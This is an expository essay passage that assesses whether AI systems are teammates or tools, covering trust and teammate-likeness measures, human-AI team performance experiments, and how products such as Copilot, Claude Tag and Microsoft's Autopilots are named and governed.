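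The assistant and paired types differ on all four characteristics. In an assistant study, a high trust score probably means the person expects the AI's next suggestion to be right. In the video game, it may mean she expects her partner to pass the ball. Suppose the correlation between trust and performance was 0.4 in all 18 assistant studies and −0.2 in all four paired studies. The equally weighted average would be 0.29, which describes neither type. A reader also couldn't tell whether trust works differently in the two types or whether the questionnaire measures different things in them.

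Researchers could pool each type separately, but three or four studies are too few for firm conclusions. Hughes and Habli also suggest that 25 of the 54 studies don't involve a team if a team must include an AI that has unique abilities and is perceived as a teammate.

Their warning that findings are unlikely to transfer between types of team is plausible, but they base it on how the teams differ and don't compare the findings. Some results might transfer well. For example, a person who gets bored supervising a reliable program may lose attention whether the program classifies photographs or flies a drone.

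### What a teammate-likeness score measures

Some researchers have tried to measure directly how far people see a machine as a teammate. *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) divides this perception into six parts: whether the machine seems able to act for itself, whether it seems to mean well, whether it and the person depend on each other, whether it builds a relationship beyond the task, whether it communicates richly, and whether it shares the person's understanding of the work.

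In an early test of a questionnaire based on the model, 232 people each rated the most advanced technology they used. Average scores were near the middle of a five-point scale. The researchers took this as a sign that people see their machines as fairly like teammates. But a middle score on an agreement scale can also mean that people neither agree nor disagree, or that they find the statements hard to apply.

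Teammate-likeness measures perception, so it can't show whether a machine is a member of the team. If a company gave its invoice software a warmer voice, users might rate its intentions as better and its communication as richer, even though everyone's work depended on it exactly as before. A silent program that the whole team relied on every night could score very low.

### Measuring what passes between members

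Interactive team cognition, a theory that Nancy Cooke and three colleagues published in 2013, offers another approach, which doesn't require asking anyone about feelings. It holds that a team's thinking happens in the interaction between its members, and that researchers should therefore study how the team communicates and coordinates as it works instead of adding up what each member knows.

In a drone crew, for example, researchers can record when the photographer gets the details of a target and whether she had to ask. A simple measure divides the number of pieces of information a member sends by the number of requests the others make. A pilot who sends 30 pieces scores 3 after receiving 10 requests, but 1.2 after receiving 25. The lower score suggests that the pilot isn't anticipating what the others need, which was the weakness of the synthetic pilot in Cooke's drone experiments. The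 measure works the same way for people and programs, and researchers don't have to decide whether the program trusts anyone.

The ratio of messages sent to requests received may not be a valid measure either, though. An agent that sent 300 messages, most of them useless, and received 10 requests would score 30. Sending messages also takes effort for a busy person and almost none for a program, so the same number of messages may reflect consideration in a person and poor filtering in a program. Researchers can correct for some of this by counting only messages that arrive in time and that someone uses.

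The records also don't show why people act as they do. Cohen and colleagues note that a person may carry out her team's decision for social reasons unrelated to trust in the team. A crew could coordinate smoothly for a month while its members grew resentful of the agent, and researchers would learn this sooner from an interview or questionnaire than from the timing of messages. Researchers also can't determine from any record of coordination whether the agent owes its teammates anything.

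### Using a concept before validating it

A defender of borrowed measures can reply that scientists often use a measure before they have a good theory of what it measures. People found thermometers useful long before they had a good theory of heat. The National Academies committee similarly recommends teamwork as a concept, although nobody knows whether models of human teams fit mixed ones.

The reply works for some purposes. If a company measures trust in one agent before and after a repair, an unusual baseline doesn't affect the measured change, because $\tau$ is the same both times and cancels out. In Leila's case, a rise from 5 to 6 means one more point of trust whether $\tau$ is 1 or 1.5. A scale may also predict which users will stop checking an agent's work, even if nobody is sure what the scale measures.

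But the baseline cancels out only if the items keep their meaning, and trust scales have no reference point as firm as freezing water is for thermometers. The experiments on labels are especially vulnerable because people may read an item about caring differently once they have heard that the software is their teammate, or feel that they ought to rate a teammate kindly. Either would raise $\tau$, and the researchers would report a rise in trust when only the way people answered had changed.

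## Whether team ideas improve design and performance

Researchers who think of machines as teammates expect better design, because research on teamwork may suggest features that engineers would otherwise leave out. They also expect better performance, because a person and a machine working as a team should achieve more than either could alone. Either benefit could occur without the other. For example, a hospital might improve its pharmacy software with a warning feature borrowed from research on surgical crews, and still find that its pharmacists and the software together catch fewer errors than the software alone.

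To support the design claim, researchers have to show that a feature from teamwork research improves results when they add it to a system and change nothing else. Even then, designers might have thought of the feature without the team idea. Researchers could test this directly by giving 40 design groups the same brief, asking half to treat the machine as a teammate and half to treat it as a supertool, and comparing how well people work with the finished systems. They have mostly tested one feature at a time, which is easier.

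The performance claim needs a different comparison. Suppose Priya, a hospital pharmacist, catches 70 of 100 wrong prescriptions on her own, her software catches 85, and the two together catch 80. With $H$ for the human's score, $A$ for the AI's and $T$ for the team's:

$$T - H = 80 - 70 = 10 \qquad\qquad T - \max(H, A) = 80 - 85 = -5$$

The software helps Priya, but together they do worse than the software alone. The National Academies committee describes an effective human-AI team as one that performs better than either part, which is a higher standard than helping the person. It is the right standard for deciding whether teamwork has added anything. But if the law requires a pharmacist to check every prescription, the hospital can't use the software alone, and catching ten more errors is a real gain.

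### From a team concept to a requirement

"Good teammates support each other" is too vague a requirement for an engineer to build or test. The table turns three behaviours from research on human teams into requirements for Priya's software. The requirements are invented examples.

| Behaviour in human teams | Requirement for the software | A similar idea from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up: noticing that a colleague is overloaded and taking on some of her work | When more than 20 prescriptions are waiting, offer to sort out the routine ones, and let Priya refuse | Load balancing, in which a network sends work to the least busy computer |
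| Pushing information: telling a colleague what she needs before she asks | Show the patient's kidney results when Priya opens a prescription whose dose depends on them | Task analysis, in which a designer lists the information that each step requires |
| Closed-loop communication: the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it | Restate each new instruction, wait for Priya to confirm it, and list it where she can see it | Network protocols, in which one computer acknowledges data from another |

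The third requirement would have helped Team Agent's users, who couldn't tell whether their instructions had lasted.

The last column suggests that engineers could have reached all three requirements without the team idea. Computers, for example, acknowledge each other's data without anyone thinking of them as colleagues. But once someone has pointed out a feature, it is easy to find another route to it. Tambe's helicopter software is better evidence that the team idea helps designers, because a theory of teamwork led him to rules he had missed, and those rules dealt with his pilots' failures. This was one programmer's experience, though, and a different theory might have worked as well.

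Designers who use team concepts still face hard choices. Lou and colleagues want AI team members to have clearly specified roles but also to be flexible about them. Priya would probably welcome software that sticks to checking doses on a normal day and helps with deliveries in an emergency. The designer has to decide what counts as an emergency in a particular pharmacy, and can't settle that from general research on teamwork.

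### Experiments with team features and training

*Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, considering a partner a teammate instead of a tool improved people's feelings and behaviour but made no significant difference to performance. In the second, a form of team training, in which people set goals and clarified roles with their partner before the task, improved feelings, behaviour and performance.

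The training worked where the idea alone had not, but it may have worked for reasons that have little to do with teams. Setting goals can also help someone who works alone, and clarifying roles tells a user what the machine will and won't do, as a good manual would. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same information in a manual and having its members set goals by themselves.

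Machines may also be able to coach people in coordination. The synthetic pilot in the drone research could demonstrate good coordination to its crew, and the National Academies report that coordination coaching also improved teamwork in mock "code blue" exercises, in which hospital staff practise reviving a patient. Better teamwork in an exercise isn't yet evidence that more patients would survive. A machine could also improve a team's coordination without being a member of the team, as a metronome can for a string quartet.

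Designers who borrow a role from human teams also have to choose which one. *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI roles. The facilitator summarised the discussion and suggested how the group might organise itself. The peer proposed ideas and answered questions. Six groups of four people solved digital escape-room puzzles with the facilitator, with the peer and without AI. The researchers split the clues between two screens so that people had to talk to each other.

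Ava sometimes helped by giving a timely hint or remembering something for the group, but she also interrupted people's thinking, added to their workload and led some of them to rely on her too much. Some groups relied on her ideas at first and later used them more thoughtfully, while others became dependent and then disillusioned. Fiona did less harm but had little effect on results, and groups often ignored her summaries when they were long, repetitive or badly timed.

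With only six groups, the experiment can't show which role is better in general. It does show that choosing a role leaves much of the design undecided. Research on human groups suggested that a facilitator should summarise, but a summary's usefulness depended on its length and timing, which the designers had to work out by testing it with people.

Some experiments on roles measure participants' opinions instead of the quality of their work. In one, *From Tool to Teammate* (Indra Widi Tamtama, I-Hsuan and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot replaced either the facilitator or a participant in design workshops. The 30 participants rated collaboration as more efficient with the chatbot in either role, but trusted humans more.

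People's opinion of an AI system can also depend on the team it joins. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), teams of three disposed of virtual bombs with text advice from AI systems built to improve their teamwork. A team's performance strongly influenced how its members rated their own teamwork but had no significant effect on how they rated the adviser. Teams with more aptitude for the task or for teamwork rated the adviser higher. A designer who looked only at the ratings might therefore mistake a team's aptitude for the quality of the adviser.

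### Better than people, or better than either

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of experiments, O'Neill and colleagues noted that researchers knew much less about how mixed teams succeed than about how human teams do. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, later pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall tended to appear when the task was to make a decision, and the combinations did better when it was to create something.

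The average loss is not very surprising because, as with Hana's invoices, a person and a program together do better than either alone only if the person can tell when to overrule the program. The experiments also predate the AI agents that companies now sell. Better AI raises the team's score, but it also raises the AI's score when working alone, which the team has to beat.

Whether teaming people with AI looks successful can depend on the comparison, as a small experiment shows. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, had teams of three send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a simulated city. Ten teams were all human, ten had two people and one AI agent, ten had one person and two agents, and ten had only agents. The mixed teams did better than the all-human teams but worse than the all-agent teams.

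The 60 human participants were online workers who spent 40 minutes on the experiment, so experienced dispatchers might have done better. The agents also couldn't use the chat, so people had little chance to coordinate with them. People in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58 per cent lower than people in all-human teams did, but these ratings didn't predict team performance.

Many newer experiments don't test AI working alone. In the first experiment of *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), 435 people, mostly working professionals, formed 122 teams. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account or similar access point, and some had one for each member. This design can show whether AI helps a team, but not whether the people improved on what ChatGPT would have produced without them.

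The second half of that title also points to a difficulty for defenders of AI teammates. If AI lets a company operate with fewer people, one could equally say that the AI has joined the team or that the company now needs less teamwork.

### One employee with AI against two without

The same difficulty affects the best-known experiment in this area. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran one-day online workshops for employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The journal version covers 791 people, who developed new product ideas for real problems in their own parts of the business, such as baby care and grooming.

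The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged the proposals.

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also seemed to provide some of the expertise that a colleague would have brought. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but people with AI made more balanced proposals whatever their background. People with AI also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than people who worked alone without it.

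This is good evidence that AI can replace some of the benefits of a colleague, but it doesn't show that the AI was a colleague. A calculator can let one bookkeeper do the work of two without being a bookkeeper itself. Shneiderman could accept every result and still call the AI a supertool. To show that the AI was a teammate even in function, the researchers would need evidence about interdependence, such as whether the AI adjusted its part of the work when the person changed hers.

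The paper's wording became more cautious between versions. The 2025 working paper anticipates workplaces where "AI itself acts as a genuine teammate", while the journal version says AI can "play an active collaborative role". The working paper says AI replicates "many" of the benefits of human collaboration, and the journal version says "some". The later wording fits the evidence better, although the title still calls AI a teammate.

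The human pairs may also have been an easy standard to match. Two people who had worked together for years might have done better than these pairs, who worked together for a single day. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked by itself, so it can't show whether employees with AI did better than AI would have alone. The journal version's analysis of separate stages suggests that AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas and that human judgement was still useful for choosing among them.

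Procter & Gamble had an interest in the research, since it gave money to the Harvard institute involved and employed four of the authors. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

Adding a capable AI system can make a team perform worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study in which the AI did the task better than people, but team performance fell because people trusted each other or the AI less and coordinated badly. This supports the committee's warning that designers who test a machine alone will miss such problems.

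### People paired with agents

An agent that can act on shared work is a better candidate for a teammate than a chatbot that only answers questions. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an online experiment with such an agent and 2,234 people. Each person spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report, partnered with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to decide whether to act. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, but 94.5 per cent of those with an agent guessed correctly.

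| Result | Two people | One person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Advertisements per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Rated quality of text, on a seven-point scale | | 0.32 higher |
| Rated quality of images, on the same scale | | 0.14 lower |

People working with an agent each made 50 per cent more advertisements than people working in human pairs. Human pairs still made more per team because they had twice as many people. An employer with two workers might reasonably prefer to give each an agent, because the two human-agent teams would make about 11.6 advertisements, compared with 7.6 from the human pair.

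But no one in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral acknowledge, so the agent may not account for the whole gain. If a person working alone would have made four advertisements, the agent added nearly two. If she would have made six, the agent added nothing, and the human partners slowed each other down. In human pairs, both people also had to confirm each submission, whereas the agent couldn't submit anything, so some of the difference may come from the rules of the task.

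The advertisements made with agents were also more alike, which could matter to a company that wants a variety of ideas. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, those made with and without agents performed about equally well. A further analysis suggests that the better text raised the rate of clicks by about 1 per cent. Only 0.14 per cent of views led to a click, so this is roughly 14 more clicks per million views.

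The experiment also offers some evidence on whether ideas about human teams apply to teams of people and AI agents. In human pairs, people whose share of friendly or emotional messages was 10 percentage points higher made about 0.4 more advertisements on average. Among people paired with an agent, those with the same difference made about 0.06 fewer, and their text was rated slightly lower.

These are correlations, so friendliness may not have caused either result. People may chat more with each other because the work is going well, and someone who makes small talk with an agent may be less interested in the task. But these results don't support giving an agent small talk just because it helps human colleagues. Rapport helps people partly by making it easier to admit a mistake or reject a partner's idea. Someone who isn't worried about offending an agent may need less rapport with it, and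 may benefit more from an agent that makes its mistakes easy to find.

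## Copilot, coworker and teammate as names for products

People usually learn what to call an AI system from the company that sells it. GitHub (2021), which Microsoft owns, launched GitHub Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". Copilot suggested lines of code or whole functions as a programmer typed. In pair programming, two people share a computer and take turns, one writing code while the other reviews it. Copilot only wrote code and left all the reviewing to the person. Developers could buy it a year later for $10 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022).

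Microsoft (2023) then extended the name to its office software with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafted documents and summarised emails and meetings. The company told users they were "always in control" and would decide what to keep, change or discard. It also said the drafts would sometimes be "usefully wrong", although a wrong draft is useful only if the user notices the mistake.

"Teammate" became a product name in 2024. Google showed a prototype called AI Teammate that May. In June, Asana (2024), which sells software for planning and tracking work, announced "AI teammates" that could sort incoming requests, ask for missing information and assign work to people. Parisi (2024), in *Asana’s Customizable AI Teammates Work Alongside Humans*, saw this as an attempt to rebrand the AI assistant. Asana used the word loosely: it also called the programs "collaborators", and its co-founder Dustin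 Moskovitz called them "highly effective coworkers".

By 2026 companies were selling agents that work in a group's shared space. Anthropic released Claude Tag that June and wrote in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) that Claude can join the chat service Slack "as a team member". Qadri and colleagues mention Claude Tag, Slackbot and Grok Bot as examples of agents that companies present as proactive teammates, though none of the three has "teammate" in its name and two have "bot".

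In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) moved beyond copilots and announced Autopilots, a category of always-on agents that act without a prompt each time. The first, Scout, schedules meetings, reserves time before deadlines and points out stalled decisions. Law (2026) notes in *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* that Scout joins group chats as a participant, which no earlier Microsoft agent had done. At a conference in November, Microsoft made Autopilot part of Copilot, alongside Chat, Cowork and Code. It also said that Agent 365, its system for managing agents, covered more than 50 million of them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026).

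"Copilot" no longer names a role. *Nadella Puts AI at the Center of Workplace Collaboration* (Davis, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Copilot "the new operating system for work". He also introduced Copilot Workspaces, in which people and agents pursue a "common goal with shared context". That description is close to the definitions of a team in human factors research, but it leaves out distinct roles.

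### What a copilot does

An airliner's copilot is a qualified pilot who checks what the captain does, takes command if the captain can't continue, and can lose their licence. The Copilot software that Microsoft sold in 2023 had none of these features, but like a copilot, it was subordinate to someone else.

Sellen and Horvitz (2024), who both work for Microsoft, defend the copilot metaphor in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals. They take the word to imply a partner that converses fluently, has skills that complement the pilot's and can act as a backup. Their main reason for defending it is that it also implies a partner that works under human direction, with the pilot making the critical decisions and having ultimate responsibility.

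Sellen and Horvitz also like the metaphor because it directs designers to aviation's lessons about automation, many of which match the National Academies' warnings about people who supervise reliable machines. Sellen and Horvitz add that in one classic study even highly motivated observers struggled to keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. They suggest that software should sometimes monitor the person, as a spelling checker does, instead of the other way round.

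These are good lessons, but most of them come from experience with autopilots, not copilots. The main example about human crews is the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, which happened partly because junior crew members were reluctant to challenge the captain. That example fits badly with the article's description of a copilot as "subservient". A good copilot accepts the captain's authority but still tells him when he is about to make a mistake, so software that went along with everything its user wanted would be a poor copilot.

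Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight doesn't always improve results, since machines can be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. They argue for a clear hierarchy partly because it shows who is accountable. This makes "copilot" a recommendation about who should be in charge, and a product can have the name without following the recommendation.

Conffab's *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025) recalls a 1992 talk in which the computer scientist Mark Weiser had already attacked the copilot metaphor. It advocates the model of a head-up display, which puts live flight data in the pilot's line of sight. A copilot takes seconds to explain something in words, while a display updates in milliseconds. Shneiderman made much the same point about the rescue robot that sent its operators text when they needed pictures. The argument is good for tasks that a person controls from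 moment to moment, but weaker for a job handed over for the night, when nobody is looking at the display.

A columnist who writes as Kode Vicious thinks coding copilots aren't good enough to deserve the name. In *The Drunken Plagiarists*, published in Communications of the ACM, the columnist complains that they guess the next word, add comments that repeat what the code makes obvious, and copy other people's work. The complaint about quality is now out of date. Anthropic reports that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65 per cent of its product team's code, though this is the company's own figure and doesn't measure quality. The complaint about copying would apply even if the code were excellent.

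In a 2024 preprint, "When copilot becomes autopilot", Advait Sarkar disagreed with Sellen and Horvitz and warned that people were drifting towards giving up control to AI, according to Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026). Two years after the preprint, Microsoft was using "autopilot" as a selling point.

"Autopilot" is in some ways a more accurate name than "Copilot". An aircraft's autopilot is equipment, and the crew are responsible for how they use it. Microsoft has therefore given its more independent product the name that suggests a colleague less strongly. But the word understates the product's initiative, because an aircraft's autopilot follows settings the pilots choose, whereas Scout detects on its own when a decision has stalled.

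In aviation, copilot is a human job, and many specialists oppose giving it to AI. NASA and the European Union have sponsored research on replacing one of an airliner's two pilots with an automated copilot, but *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that computer scientists and human factors experts warn against this.

### The names and what the products do

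A coworker has a job, with duties and an employer, and can take initiative within those duties. Anthropic and Microsoft both sell a product called Cowork, a name that describes an activity more than a worker. Anthropic recommends its version for personal work on a user's own files, and Claude Tag for work that a team shares. Anthropic's Cowork usually operates with the user's own credentials, while Claude Tag has access that an administrator has set up for the team, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Launches Claude Tag, Bringing an AI Teammate Directly Into Slack*. This makes Claude Tag more like a coworker than Cowork is, because employees don't normally work under a colleague's login.

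The table compares four products. The last column is based on companies' product announcements and presentations, which are not contract terms and so don't settle who would have to pay for a mistake.

| Product | Who starts the work | Own account | What needs approval | Memory across people | Whom the company puts in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2023) | The user, with a prompt | No; it shows only data its user can access | The user accepts, edits or discards each draft | Draws on shared files, but works for one person | The user, "as the author" |
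| Asana's AI teammates (2024) | A person, or a request that comes in | Unspecified | People are "in the loop", but Asana names no particular actions | Uses the company's shared record of tasks and goals | People in general |
| Claude Tag (2026) | Anyone in the channel, or the agent if "ambient" behaviour is on | Yes | Use of a member's personal connections; administrators limit the rest in advance | Yes, within the channels administrators choose | Administrators control access, and a log shows who requested each task |
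| Microsoft's Autopilots (2026) | The user or the agent | Yes | Sensitive actions, if the company requires it | Learns how its user works and draws on shared messages and files | A named person for each agent |

The two newest products can start work themselves and have their own accounts, so the change in vocabulary reflects a change in function. Users also control them differently. They judged every draft from the 2023 Copilot, but with the newer agents they mostly decide in advance what kinds of things the agent may do.

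Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for comparing Claude Tag to a teammate. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so unlike in a private chat, anyone can see what it is working on and continue where the last person stopped. But a shared spreadsheet also allows both, so the comparison depends more on the agent's memory and initiative.

Microsoft argues that giving an agent its own account improves accountability, because the log then attributes each action to a known agent instead of an anonymous shared account. This helps a company find out what happened but doesn't establish who should answer for the result. That responsibility falls to a named person, and the IT department can also block the agent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026). This arrangement would have helped with Team Agent, where several people contributed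 to a mistake that none of them had decided on.

However, both companies control their agents in ways that people rarely control teammates. A Claude working for the sales team won't pass its memories to one working for engineering. A person who worked with both teams would remember everything, and her colleagues would rely on her discretion. Nadella justified such limits by saying that nobody can simply trust a technology this powerful while the models remain so hard to understand and align, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot*. He proposed separating the intelligence that a model provides from the authority that a company gives it. That is sensible, but it fits poorly with Microsoft's claim, at the same event, that employees can tag an Autopilot "like a colleague". These products use permissions to impose limits that teammates observe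 partly out of obligation.

### Where independent game developers draw the line

Most of these products are for offices, where many tasks are routine. Panchanadikar and Freeman (2026), in *A Potential Teammate?*, studied small creative teams instead. They interviewed 15 independent game developers, 13 of them part-time, who had used generative AI in their projects. The researchers thought it would be too simple to ask only whether AI is a teammate or not, so they analysed the answers in terms of independence and interdependence. Independence is the ability to act on one's own initiative towards shared goals, while interdependence is the ability to coordinate with other members and respond to their actions and needs.

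The developers thought AI lacked important parts of both. One said his human teammates would walk over to him with a new idea, while AI only replied when he spoke to it. Another said AI had no taste of its own, whereas with a teammate "I have to consider what they want out of the project as well". On interdependence, a developer complained that AI ignored his team's standards and picked whatever technology was popular. Several developers trusted people more than AI because they had relationships with them.

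The interviews took place between April and July 2024, and some of the complaints are now out of date, since Claude Tag remembers what happens in its channel and can speak first. The point about what a teammate wants is less dated. If a writer wants the game to end sadly, the others have to take her wish into account even if they overrule her. An agent can propose the same ending, but nobody has to worry that it will be disappointed. William Clancey made a similar point when he said that a true collaborator needs a personal project.

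The developers still wanted AI to do a good deal. They suggested it could take notes, offer first ideas for a discussion and write tedious code. One wanted to use it as a "line developer", like a line cook, to produce small pieces that he would put together. He also imagined a program that checked the project every hour and told two people to talk if they expected different things.

Claude Tag's ambient mode does something close to this when it follows up on conversations that have gone quiet. Anthropic presents such an agent as a teammate, while Panchanadikar and Freeman describe what the developers wanted as background infrastructure. So people can want a machine to do the same things but call it by different names.

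The study had 15 volunteers, too few to show how common these views are. The two qualities came from earlier research rather than from the developers, so the distinction between teammate and tool is partly the researchers' own.

### Why sellers like these names

One plausible reason for these names is that a familiar role makes a strange product less alarming. The communications consultancy maslansky, in *Is your AI communication sending the wrong signal?* (2026), credits "Copilot" with helping sceptical or anxious people understand Microsoft's product, because the name kept humans visibly in charge. As a firm that advises on wording, it has an interest in believing that the name helped. In *AI*, a blog post about names such as CoCounsel, Worlock repeats an explanation from colleagues in marketing that buyers don't like to feel threatened and that a product that could "eat your job" is hard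 to sell.

This is anecdotal, but some of the companies' own statements fit it. In Asana's 2024 announcement, an Anthropic product manager spoke of "supportive teammates, augmenting human intelligence rather than replacing it". If the aim was to reassure employees, though, "teammate" may have been a poor choice, because in one of the labelling experiments people felt slightly more secure in their jobs when the researchers called the AI a tool.

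Asana also had a more specific reason to talk about teams. It had grown by charging for each employee who used its software, and agents that do the work of several employees threaten that income. Its share price fell from $19 to a low of $5.38 within a year, according to Fortune (2026), and its new chief executive was presenting the company as the layer that coordinates people and agents. TechIntelPro's *Asana Unveils Operating System for Human-Agent Teams* (2026) reports that by June it was calling its product the "operating system for human-agent teams". If agents are members of teams, customers still need software to coordinate them. Asana therefore has a motive to describe agents this way, though the description may still be accurate.

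A seller might also hope that customers will compare the price of a "coworker" with a salary instead of with other software. The way these products are priced gives little evidence of this. Anthropic charges for Claude Tag's work in channels by usage, with no extra fee per person, and Microsoft plans to bill for Autopilot by consumption. A seller that charged $10 a month per programmer would earn $200 from a firm with 20 programmers, but only $120 if agents let the firm produce as much software with 12. Charging by usage protects the seller from that loss, but it doesn't tie the price to anyone's wage. Unlike an employee on a salary, the agent costs less in a quiet month.
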